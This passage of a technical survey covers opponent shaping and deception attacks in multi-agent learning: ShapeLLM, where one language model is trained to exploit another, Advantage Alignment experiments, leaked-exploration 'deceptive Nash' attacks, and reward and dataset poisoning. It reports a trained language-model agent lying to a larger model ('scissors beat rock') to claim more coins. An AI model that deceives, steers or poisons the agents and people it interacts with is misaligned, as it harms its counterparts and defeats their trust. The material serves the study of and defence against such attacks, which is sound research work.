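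If every agent plans this way, the result is what Kim and colleagues call an active equilibrium, a starting policy and an update rule for each agent such that no agent can raise its long-run average reward by changing its own policy and rule while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the policies no longer change.

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* that active equilibrium is preferable to Nash equilibrium because it includes better outcomes. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, both players can follow rules that alternate between the two choices and earn 1.5 each on average. In another of their examples, players sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma through tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move. This works only if the last round is negligible, since a player who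 knew which round was last would gain by defecting in it.

An active equilibrium can also be exploitative. Suppose firm 1's rule is to hold its output at 6 and firm 2's rule is to follow its profit gradient in small steps. Firm 2 then earns 9 in the long run, and no other rule would earn it more. Firm 1 earns 18, and it cannot average more against the gradient rule as long as the price stays positive, because varying its output would cost more than it gained from firm 2's delayed response. Neither firm has a reason to change its rule, although firm 2 earns 7 less than at the Nash equilibrium.

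### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another's learning only by playing with it. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each prompt described the game and its payoffs, and the model replied with a single token, such as C or D. Both learned by PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

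Training consisted of trials, each with five games running in parallel. Each game had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner saw only the previous round and updated after every episode. The shaper also saw how often each joint action had occurred so far in the trial, and it updated only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues call this method ShapeLLM. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The results are averages per round over five training runs, or ten for the Chicken baseline:

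| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this version of Chicken, when one player goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets 3 and the one who swerves gets 1. Each run with two naive learners ended at one of the two pure equilibria. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and always reached the equilibrium where it got 3. The opponent was then best-responding, so it could not gain by going straight.

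In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player got 0. The shaper got close to 4 by defecting while its opponent cooperated, which left the opponent close to 0. The opponent was not best-responding, since it could have got at least 1 by always defecting. Fixed extortion could not have pushed a best-responding opponent that low. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, then held it steady while the opponent continued to cooperate, and finally reduced it further. It is unclear how long the exploitation would last if the opponent kept learning. An opponent that almost always cooperates has few chances to discover that defecting gives it a higher score, but it probably would eventually.

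### Why a model can lose at matching pennies

The naive model's loss of 0.99 per round at matching pennies is consistent with the theorem that no attacker can gain lastingly from a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game, because the naive model was not a no-regret learner. In the final games, heads against heads and tails against tails occurred about equally often, so the shaper showed each side about half the time. The naive model would have averaged about 0 by showing the same side in every round, so its external regret was about 0.99 per round.

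PPO is not guaranteed to have low regret in games. The scores also come from games played after training, when the naive model had stopped updating, and a fixed policy can be predictable. For example, if the naive model always shows tails after both players show heads, and heads after both show tails, the shaper can alternate between heads and tails and win every round.

The training settings may also have helped the shaper by giving it an opponent that learned unusually slowly. At the usual learning rate, two naive models playing matching pennies settled on predictable choices instead of randomizing, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the naive learners' rate to a tenth of that for this game.

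### How robust the attack was

The shaper's success did not depend on the naive model's initial bias toward either action. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the letters that stood for the actions so that the naive model initially chose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper still averaged 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.98 in matching pennies and 2.98 in Chicken.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the opponent's rose to 0.53. When it listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by choosing the first action almost every time. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the researchers then had to add an exploration bonus, and in one of the five Chicken runs both models still ended up swerving. They also adjusted the shaper's training settings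 for different games and opponents, so an attacker who could not practise against the victim might do worse.

Another experiment tested whether the shaper benefited just from seeing more of the past. One of two naive learners received the counts of joint actions within the current episode, but still updated after every episode. This gave it no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, it averaged 2.60, but this was due to the two models' starting behavior. Its average fell to 1.00 when the other model's actions were labeled with different letters.

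ShapeLLM could also steer opponents to outcomes that were better for both players. In a stag hunt that paid each player 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The naive opponent, whose rewards had not changed, then learned to cooperate and averaged 2.86 instead of 1. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards did not work, because the shaper then cooperated while its opponent defected.

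### When both agents shape

A LOLA agent treats its opponent as naive, which is wrong if the opponent is shaping too. *COLA* describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". In the two-firm market, if both firms use LOLA and assume a step size of 0.5, each expects the other to back down. They settle at outputs of

12 / (3 − 0.5) = 4.8,

and each earns about 11.5 instead of 16. If they also include the third term that LOLA leaves out, each acts as a Stackelberg leader and produces 6, so the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

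*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes such failures to agents that act on the assumption that the opponent will respond. Its method keeps the third term but weakens the shaping term near rest points of the ordinary gradient rule. Two learners using this method in the market therefore stay at the Nash outputs of 4 once they reach them.

The failure can be much worse in Chicken. Lu and colleagues used a version in which each player gets −100 for a crash, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each drove straight to teach the other to swerve. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy, and against LOLA it ended up swerving and averaged −0.94. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its starting policy, it could commit first and averaged 0.5, while LOLA averaged −1.5.

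In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual shaping usually has better results because each player influences the other by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. With exact gradients, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that predicted a LOLA learner's update instead of a naive learner's, but it gained nothing against LOLA. They left open whether an attacker with a wider search could do better. M-FOS later did, averaging −0.73 while LOLA averaged −2.09.

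Two M-FOS agents also learned to cooperate, averaging −1.01, but the order of training mattered. Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because independent learning in the meta-game is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point.

### Learning within an episode

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to what has happened earlier in a conversation. This in-context learning can make it vulnerable to shaping. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this with small sequence models that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. They separated the process into three steps, using ten runs for each:

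1. They trained a model against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it was facing and to find the best response within the episode.
2. They froze this model and trained a second one against it. The second model learned to extort the first, which adapted by cooperating on unfavourable terms.
3. They trained two extortionate models against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within an episode, and their weight updates then reinforced the change until both were cooperating.

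The same outcome appeared without separate steps when models spent half their games against fixed strategies and half against other learning models. Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection if the models were told who their opponent was, or if they never met the fixed strategies. In both cases they had no need to learn about opponents during play, so the other model had no learning to shape. The experiments did not use large language models, but Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over because those models also learn in context.

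### Advantage Alignment

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduces Advantage Alignment, which avoids this problem. The method assumes that an opponent is more likely to choose actions it estimates to be more valuable. A shaper can then influence the opponent through these estimates, without predicting how the opponent's parameters will change.

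An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Let A¹ₜ and A²ₜ be the two agents' advantages in round t. An ordinary policy gradient makes agent 1's action more likely if A¹ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹ₖ,

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum records how well agent 1 has been doing recently. Suppose β and γ are 1, and an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. If agent 1's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −3, and it becomes less likely. Agent 1 therefore learns to help the other agent when things have gone well for it, and to stop helping when they have not.

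In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even those that started out fairly cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained without the alignment term ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point a round, while those trained with it earned 2.96.

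Another test, Trust-and-Split, involved conversation. In each round, the two players receive private rock-paper-scissors hands. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then both propose how many coins to take. They earn the most in total if they report their hands truthfully and give the coins to the player who values them more. The table shows average rewards per round:

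| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The aligned models did almost as well against greedy opponents as greedy models did. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

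Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit fixed opponents. Against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to outperform its opponent after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed more coins by falsely telling the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against an aligned model, the new agent learned to cooperate instead, because the aligned model retaliated against greed. The method is not fully reliable, as two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour and all three attempts with Olmo 3 7B broke down. Training also requires access to the other agent's advantages, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

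Whether such cooperation is desirable also depends on how it affects people outside the game. If the two firms in the market learned to reward each other's restraint, they might each cut output from 4 to 3. Both would earn more, but buyers would pay 6 instead of 4.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a problem where the benefits of cooperation are more widely shared. In their simulation, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors choose which companies to fund. Companies trained with Advantage Alignment spent less on mitigation than those trained with PPO but timed their spending better, and total wealth was higher. However, Duque and colleagues had to make each dollar of mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation,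 because cooperation would otherwise have gained the companies and investors almost nothing.

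## Displaced equilibria from leaked exploration

LOLA needs its opponent's payoffs, and M-FOS needs many practice runs against its opponent. An attacker needs neither if it learns in advance which direction the victim will explore and coordinates its own moves with that exploration.

### Estimating a gradient from trial moves

The gradient rule for the two-firm market assumed that firm 2 could calculate how its profit changes with its output, which is 12 − 2x₂ − x₁. A firm that knows neither the demand curve nor its rival's output sees only the profit it made, but it can still estimate this gradient by varying its output at random. In each round, firm 2 draws z₂, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and produces x₂ + δz₂, where δ is the size of the trial move. If its profit is u₂, its estimate of the gradient is

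g₂ = u₂z₂ / δ,

and it moves its central output x₂ a small step in the direction of g₂. Abraham Flaxman, Adam Kalai and Brendan McMahan introduced this method in 2005.

A single estimate is too noisy to be much use. Suppose firm 1 produces 4, firm 2's central output is also 4, and δ is 0.5. Firm 2 earns 15.75 whether it tries 4.5 or 3.5, so its estimate is either +31.5 or −31.5. The two estimates average to 0, which is the true gradient at the Nash equilibrium. With small steps, the errors largely cancel over many rounds.

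Firm 1 also makes trial moves, so its output jumps between 4.5 and 3.5. If the two firms' trial moves are independent, firm 1 is equally likely to produce more or less than usual whichever way firm 2 is experimenting. Firm 1's trial moves then add noise to firm 2's estimates without changing their average.

### Copying the victim's trial moves

Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, examine what happens when the trial moves are not independent. Before choosing its output, the attacker receives a signal about the victim's current trial move:

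θ = λz₂ + w.

Here w is noise, and λ varies at random around an average of Γ, which measures the strength of the leak. Neither may depend on the current trial moves. In a round in which the attacker receives nothing, λ and w are both zero, so missed signals only lower Γ. The attacker adds the signal to its own trial move, multiplied by a gain c that it chooses, and produces

x₁ + δz₁ + cδθ.

It never touches the victim's profit reports, as reward poisoning would.

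The effect on the victim depends on the product κ = cΓ, the combined leak and gain. An attacker that receives the signal in only half the rounds can make up for this by doubling c. With κ = 0.5, firm 1 produces on average a quarter of a unit more whenever firm 2 tries half a unit more. If both central outputs are 4, firm 2 observes the following:

| Firm 2 tries | Firm 1's average output | Firm 2's average profit | Firm 2's average profit without copying |
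|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.25 | 14.625 | 15.75 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 16.625 | 15.75 |

Firm 2's estimates now average (14.625 − 16.625) / (2 × 0.5) = −2 instead of 0, so it cuts its output.

In general, the victim's average estimate is its true gradient plus κ times the effect of the attacker's action on the victim's payoff. Each extra unit from firm 1 costs firm 2 x₂, so firm 2 follows

12 − 2x₂ − x₁ − κx₂.

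Games with more complicated payoffs add a small error that disappears as δ shrinks. The term with κ does not disappear, because the copied move shrinks along with the trial move. Firm 1's own estimate stays correct on average because firm 1 multiplies its profit by z₁, which is independent of both the leak and firm 2's trial move.

Firm 2's estimate is accurate for the experiments, since firm 1 did produce more whenever firm 2 did. But firm 2 is wrong to apply it to lasting changes. If firm 2 permanently changes its central output, firm 1 keeps following its own gradient instead of copying the change.

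### The deceptive Nash equilibrium

Tang and colleagues call the point where learning now settles the deceptive Nash equilibrium. It is the Nash equilibrium of the game that the victim's biased estimates describe, with the attacker's payoffs unchanged. With κ = 0.5 in the two-firm market, it solves

12 − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0 and 12 − 2.5x₂ − x₁ = 0,

which gives x₁ = 4.5 and x₂ = 3. At this point firm 2 earns an average of 13.125 whether it tries 3.5 or 2.5, so it has no reason to move. Other values of κ give other equilibria:

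| κ | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 4.29 | 3.43 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 23.0 | 11.5 |

These are the profits at the central outputs. The trial moves lower each firm's profit slightly, by at most 0.75 in these examples when δ is 0.5 and the leak is perfect, and by much less when δ is smaller.

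With κ = 0.5, firm 1 earns more than its Stackelberg profit of 18 while best-responding to firm 2's central output. Firm 2's best response to firm 1's output of 4.5 would be to produce 3.75 and earn 14.06, but it does not do this, so the rest point is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game. Firm 2's external regret stays at about 0.56 per round however long it learns. The earlier result that a settled attacker cannot beat the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner does not apply here, because no-regret guarantees assume that the opponent moves without knowing the learner's current random draw, and the leak breaks that assumption.

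The first row of the table shows why the sign of the gain matters. If firm 1 used the leak to best-respond to each trial move, it would produce half a unit less for every extra unit from firm 2, so κ would be −0.5. Firm 2 would then learn that raising its own output makes firm 1 cut back, and it would settle at the Stackelberg leader's output of 6.

### When the attack converges, and when it pays

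The convergence theorem covers strongly monotone games in which the players' actions lie in a bounded range. It requires

μ − |c| L ‖Γ‖ > 0,

where μ is the strong monotonicity constant, ‖Γ‖ is the size of the leak, and L limits how fast the attacker's effect on the victim's payoff can change. Both μ and L are 1 in the two-firm market, so the theorem applies when κ is between −1 and 1. The condition is cautious. In this market the biased game stays strongly monotone for every positive κ.

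If the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/k at a suitable rate, the expected squared distance between the players' central actions and the deceptive Nash equilibrium after k rounds is at most

M / (δ²k) + Rδ²,

where M and R are constants that depend on the game and the attack. The first term fades with time, but the second remains because the trial moves never stop. A smaller δ lowers the second term and slows the decline of the first, so guaranteeing half the squared error takes about four times as many rounds. Honest play has the same trade-off. A victim that checked only whether its learning was converging would therefore see nothing unusual.

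Two further theorems concern Nash equilibria that are not at the edge of the allowed range. The equilibrium shifts if the attacker's action affects the victim's payoff there and the leak carries information about that effect. For example, a victim choosing amounts of several goods might leak only its experiments with one of them, and the attacker could then bias only that good's part of the victim's gradient. For the attacker to benefit, its payoff must also depend on the victim's action, and that action must shift in a direction that matters to the attacker. Some range of gains on one side of zero then improves the attacker's payoff.

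Raising the gain weakens the guarantee, because M and R grow. The attacker also has to keep its central action further from the edge of its range to leave room for larger trial moves.

### A simulation and three defences

Tang and colleagues simulated two players who each divide their demand between two shared resources. Apart from a small penalty for exceeding certain amounts, each resource works like the two-firm market, with cost in place of profit. The attacker received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and used a gain of 0.8, so κ was 0.6. Over 300 runs, average play approached the deceptive Nash equilibrium:

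| | Nash equilibrium | Deceptive Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's use of the two resources | 0.67, 2.00 | 0.48, 1.44 |
| Attacker's use of the two resources | 2.67, 1.00 | 2.76, 1.26 |
| Victim's cost | −4.44 | −3.68 |
| Attacker's cost | −8.11 | −9.26 |

The attacker's cost fell by about 1.15, and the victim's rose by about 0.77.

The researchers then tried three countermeasures:

- **Delay:** the attacker receives each signal one round late. The victim draws a new trial move every round, so the old one says nothing about the current one.
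- **Sign masking:** after the leak, the victim privately reverses its trial move with probability one half. The attacker then moves with the victim half the time and against it half the time.
- **Resampling:** after the leak, the victim discards its trial move and draws another.

With each of them, play returned to near the ordinary Nash equilibrium. All three reduce the correlation between the signal and the trial move to zero. The lasting bias is the product of this correlation, the attacker's gain and the attacker's effect on the victim's payoff, so the bias is zero too, whatever the gain or the payoffs. A victim may also be safe because the leak happens to carry no information about the attacker's effect on the victim, but this depends on payoffs at an equilibrium the victim has not yet found.

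Zero correlation protects only against this mechanism. Firm 1 could still hold its output at 6, which needs no leak, and earn 18.

### From sine waves to random moves

The first version of the attack, in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024), targets a learning method in which each player continuously varies its action in a small sine wave and multiplies its measured payoff by the same wave. Each player uses a different frequency, so the other players' waves average out, leaving only the effect of the player's own variation. The paper compares the frequency to a secret key in cryptography. An attacker that knows the victim's frequency can add a copy of the victim's wave to its own action. If the copy is out of step, its effect shrinks with the cosine of the phase error, so an error of 60 degrees halves the effect and 90 degrees removes it.

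The main example is a market in which two firms set prices. Each unit costs 30 to make, and the firms always sell 100 units between them. Consumers prefer the victim's product, and the attacker sells 5 units for every 1 by which its price is below the victim's. The outcome depends on the strength of the copied wave, which plays the part of κ:

| Strength of the copy | Victim's price | Attacker's price | Victim's profit | Attacker's profit |
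|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 889 | 889 |
| 0.793 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

In the simulation, the attacker aimed for a profit of 1,000. It did not need to know either firm's profit formula, because it kept adjusting the strength of the copy until its own measured profit reached the target. The victim ended up charging too much and earning less than at the Nash equilibrium.

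A strength below 0.75 would have left both firms better off, though buyers pay more in every case. The paper's term for deception that benefits both firms is "benevolent deception". As with price leadership, the victim gains from raising its price if its rival follows. At a strength of 0.5, the attacker's copied moves match its true best response, so the victim learns the price that a Stackelberg leader would choose.

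*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* also concludes that a greedy attacker can reach any profit in such a market. This conclusion depends on the assumption that total sales never fall, however high the prices. Once the attacker's profit passes 2,000, the formula gives the victim negative sales. In other games, the attainable profit is limited, and an attacker that aims beyond the limit may make the system unstable.

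Tang, Krstic and Poveda extended the method in two 2025 papers. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* replaced the sine waves with random noise, so the attacker has to measure the victim's noise as it happens rather than just know a frequency. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* returned to sine waves and allowed any number of price-setting firms. There the victim sets its price as if the attacker's product were less attractive than it is. This effect is stronger when the product is more attractive, so firms with popular brands are more powerful attackers.

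These earlier results guarantee convergence only from starting points near the deceptive equilibrium. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* removed that restriction for strongly monotone games and showed that a rough, intermittent signal is enough.

### Who could see another player's experiments?

The evidence for this attack comes from proofs and simulations, and none of these papers documents a leak in a real system. Tang and colleagues mention intercepted communications and noisy sensors as possible sources. A firm might also leak its trial moves by generating them with a predictable random number generator.

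The most plausible route may need no secret access. The signal can be a noisy measurement of the victim's action, so the attacker only needs to move second. Suppose a shop posts a trial price for an hour and then counts its sales. A rival that checks the price and responds within minutes can correlate its own price with the experiment. Sign masking and resampling would not help, because the rival sees the final price. The shop would need to measure its sales before the rival could respond, or hold each of two prices for several weeks and compare the results, since this attacker copies only brief trial moves.

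### Beyond strongly monotone games

The convergence theorem assumes strong monotonicity, which rules out matching pennies, markets with whole-number outputs and most games between neural networks. The formula for the bias requires only smooth payoffs, so a leak would still distort the victim's gradient in a smooth game that is not strongly monotone, but we could not use the theorem to predict where learning ends up.

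*Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) gives a partial guarantee for agents such as wheeled robots, whose possible movements depend on their current position. If an equilibrium is stable without deception, a small enough amount of copying moves it slightly and leaves it stable. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't cover strong copying or learners that start far from the equilibrium.

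None of these theorems cover a Q-learner that chooses from a list of whole-number outputs, but a leak could hurt it too. In the earlier example of a flooded trial period, firm 2 was stuck at an output of 2 but could have escaped by experimenting again. If firm 1 knows when firm 2 is about to explore, it can flood the market only in those rounds, so that larger outputs look worse than 2 every time firm 2 tries them.

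### When both players copy

The victim may have a leak of its own. If both firms in the two-firm market copy each other's trial moves with κ = 0.5, each follows a biased gradient, and both settle at an output of 12/3.5 ≈ 3.43. The profits for each combination are as follows, with firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2 does not copy | Firm 2 copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 does not copy** | 16, 16 | 13.5, 20.25 |
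| **Firm 1 copies** | 20.25, 13.5 | 17.6, 17.6 |

Each firm earns more by copying, whatever the other does, and both earn more when both copy than when neither does. Buyers lose because the price rises from 4 to 5.14. If κ were 1 for both firms, their trial moves would be identical. Each would then learn what happens when both change output together, and they would settle at an output of 3 each, which maximises their joint profit.

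*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* reports a similar result for its price-setting market. When both firms deceived each other, they reached target profits of 1,200 and 1,800, compared with 889 and 222 at the Nash equilibrium. Their prices rose to about 70 and 56.

Mutual copying requires a leak of the random draws themselves, since two firms cannot both wait to see what the other has done. In the model that Abdelgalil and colleagues use, copying changes the directions in which the agents can move as well as what they learn. Unlike one-sided copying, mutual copying at certain strengths may leave the agents unable to move their joint state in some directions, and the stability results then no longer apply.

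## Poisoned rewards and paid steering

An attacker with access to the victim's profit reports can change them directly, whereas an attacker with leaked exploration distorts the victim's experiments and leaves the reports unchanged. In an earlier example, firm 1 subtracted 3 from firm 2's reports for every unit firm 2 sold, and the firms settled at outputs of 5 and 2. At those outputs, the attack understates firm 2's profit by 6 in every round, so anyone who compares the reports with the firm's bank account will notice. A more careful attacker can produce the same outputs with reports that become accurate once learning has settled.

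### Shifting one firm's reports

*Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general attack method for strongly monotone games. The attacker shifts the victim's profit curve sideways by δ, then vertically until its peak lies on the true curve.

In the two-firm market, let B = (12 − x₁)/2 be firm 2's true best response. Its true profit is B² − (x₂ − B)². With δ = 1, the attacker reports

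B² − 1 − (x₂ − (B − 1))²

instead, which peaks at B − 1. The falsification, meaning the reported profit minus the true one, is

2(B − 1 − x₂).

Firm 2 therefore learns to produce one unit less than its true best response, while firm 1 best-responds as usual. The two conditions are x₂ = (12 − x₁)/2 − 1 and x₁ = (12 − x₂)/2, which give outputs of about 2.67 for firm 2 and 4.67 for firm 1. Firm 2 earns about 12.4 and firm 1 about 21.8, compared with 16 each at the Nash equilibrium. With firm 1 at 4.67, firm 2 would see these profits:

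| Firm 2's output | True profit | Reported profit | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 9.4 | 11.4 | +2 |
| 2.67 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0 |
| 3.67 | 13.4 | 11.4 | −2 |
| 4.67 | 12.4 | 8.4 | −4 |

The report is accurate at the output where firm 2 settles and false at every other output. The attack amounts to a fictitious charge of 2 per unit and a fictitious refund of 2(B − 1). The refund depends only on firm 1's output, so it does not affect firm 2's choice. At the rest point, it exactly cancels the charge. With δ = 1.5, the charge is 3 per unit and the firms settle at 5 and 2, as in the cruder attack.

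The attacker has to see both firms' outputs and know the victim's profit function, but it does not need to know how either firm learns. Yao and colleagues assume only that the firms' algorithms would converge to the Nash equilibrium of any strongly monotone game, so the falsified game must also be strongly monotone. In Cournot markets this holds for any shift, but in some other games it is guaranteed only for small shifts.

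Poisoning a firm's reports does not always hurt that firm. If δ is −1, firm 2 produces one unit more than its best response, and the firms settle at 3.33 and 5.33. Firm 2 then earns 17.8 and firm 1 only 11.1, so an outsider could hurt firm 1 by poisoning its rival. An attacker who poisons both firms has more control. By shifting each firm's curve down by 1.5, it could make both produce 3, the cartel output, and the reports would again be accurate at the rest point.

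### What the attack costs

The attacker has to falsify reports only while learning continues. In the two-firm market, if both outputs are within 0.1 of the new rest point, the falsification is at most 0.3. It shrinks in proportion to the distance from that point, so total falsification grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds only if the firms' trial moves also shrink, because the attacker must falsify the result of every trial away from the rest point.

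Suppose that after t rounds the average of the distance to equilibrium raised to the power p is at most proportional to t^(−pα), so a larger α means faster convergence. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected total falsification over T rounds is then at most proportional to

T^(1 − pα/(p + 1)).

A remark after the theorem prints p + α in the denominator, but the proof and the later results use p + 1.

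They apply this to two algorithms that learn only from a player's own payoffs. One is MAMD, which Mario Bravo, David Leslie and Panayotis Mertikopoulos published in 2018. The other is MD-SCB, a faster method by Wenjia Ba and colleagues. For both, p is 2. The last column ignores constants:

| Algorithm | α | Bound on total falsification | Average per round over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
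| MD-SCB | 1/4 | T^(5/6) | 0.10 |
| MAMD | 1/6 | T^(8/9) | 0.22 |

These bounds are conservative. In the two-firm market, the falsification is proportional to the distance itself, which on average shrinks at least as fast as t^(−α). The total falsification is therefore at most of order T^(1 − α), which is T^(3/4) for MD-SCB and T^(5/6) for MAMD.

### Slower learning as a defence

If fast learners are cheap to corrupt, slowing down should make them more robust. MD-SCB's step size shrinks in proportion to t^(−φ), and φ = 0.5 gives the fastest convergence. Yao and colleagues show that if an attacker's total falsification is of order T^ρ, the mean squared distance from the true equilibrium is at most of the order of the largest of

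T^(φ − 1), T^(−φ) and T^(ρ − (φ + 1)/2).

The algorithm still converges to the true equilibrium if ρ is below (φ + 1)/2. A larger φ raises this limit but slows convergence when nobody is attacking:

| φ | Mean squared distance without an attack | Tolerates total falsification below | Increase in rounds needed to halve the mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | T^(−0.5) | T^0.75 | 4 times |
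| 0.7 | T^(−0.3) | T^0.85 | 10 times |
| 0.9 | T^(−0.1) | T^0.95 | 1,024 times |

Smaller steps help partly because MD-SCB combines them with larger trial moves, which reduce how much a false report distorts the gradient estimate.

In the two-firm market, the limits in the table are the best possible, because the shifting attack needs a total of at most order T^((φ + 1)/2). For strongly monotone games in general, Yao and colleagues leave a gap between the total their attack needs and the total MD-SCB provably withstands.

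The trade-off between speed and robustness is clearest when one tunes a single algorithm. Across algorithms, a slower one is not necessarily safer. MAMD converges more slowly than MD-SCB, but its best guarantee holds only for attack totals below T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for MD-SCB at its fastest. MAMD's fastest setting also has its best guarantee, so the theory shows no trade-off for MAMD under this attack.

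Yao and colleagues simulated Cournot markets with 10, 50 and 100 firms, poisoning only one firm in each. The price was 10 minus 0.05 times total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Outputs approached the Nash equilibrium without an attack but settled elsewhere under attack in all three markets. With MD-SCB, the displacement was smaller when there were more firms. For both MD-SCB and MAMD, the total amount the attacker falsified grew sublinearly with time and was smallest against the settings that converged fastest. In one 10-firm market, the attack also lowered the firms' combined profits.

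The defence is hard to use because a firm must choose its step size before it knows how much falsification it will face. If it expects none, it has little reason to take a thousand times as long to learn. No step size protects it from an attacker that falsifies a fixed amount in every round.

### Falsified datasets

Many agents learn offline, from a fixed record of past play. An attacker who can edit the record needs to act only once, before training begins.

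In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues study two-player zero-sum Markov games in which an attacker edits the learners' recorded data to make a chosen joint policy look like the only Nash equilibrium. They define the policy's "unique Nash set" as all the games in which it is the only Nash equilibrium. A finite record never identifies the game exactly, so the learners consider a range of plausible games. The attack succeeds exactly when every game that is plausible given the edited record is in the unique Nash set.

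Suppose two programs will learn matching pennies from a record, and an attacker wants both always to show heads. The record gives the matching player an average of +1 when both show heads and −1 when the coins differ. The attacker changes two of these averages:

| Matching player, opponent | True payoff to the matching player | Falsified payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | −1 | 0.1 |
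| Tails, heads | −1 | −1 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 1 |

If the opponent shows heads, the matching player now prefers heads because it gets 0 instead of −1. If the matching player shows heads, the opponent also prefers heads because it would lose 0.1 by showing tails and nothing by showing heads. Both preferences are strict and the game is zero-sum, so both players showing heads is the only equilibrium. The matching player then wins every round of the real game.

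A gap of 0.1 is enough only if the learners trust the averages completely. If they allow for an error of up to 0.2 in each average, the opponent prefers tails in some of the games they consider plausible. The attacker would then need a gap of more than 0.4, which it could create by raising the second entry to 0.5.

*Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why the attacker should plan for all the learners together. In its example, two learners each choose action 1 or 2:

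| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is better for each learner whatever the other does, so an attacker who wants both to choose it doesn't need to change anything. But in one learner's records, without the other's actions, the reward is 3 or 1 for action 1 and 2 or 0 for action 2. These ranges overlap, so an attack designed for a single learner would waste effort separating them.

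### Altering actions and rewards during play

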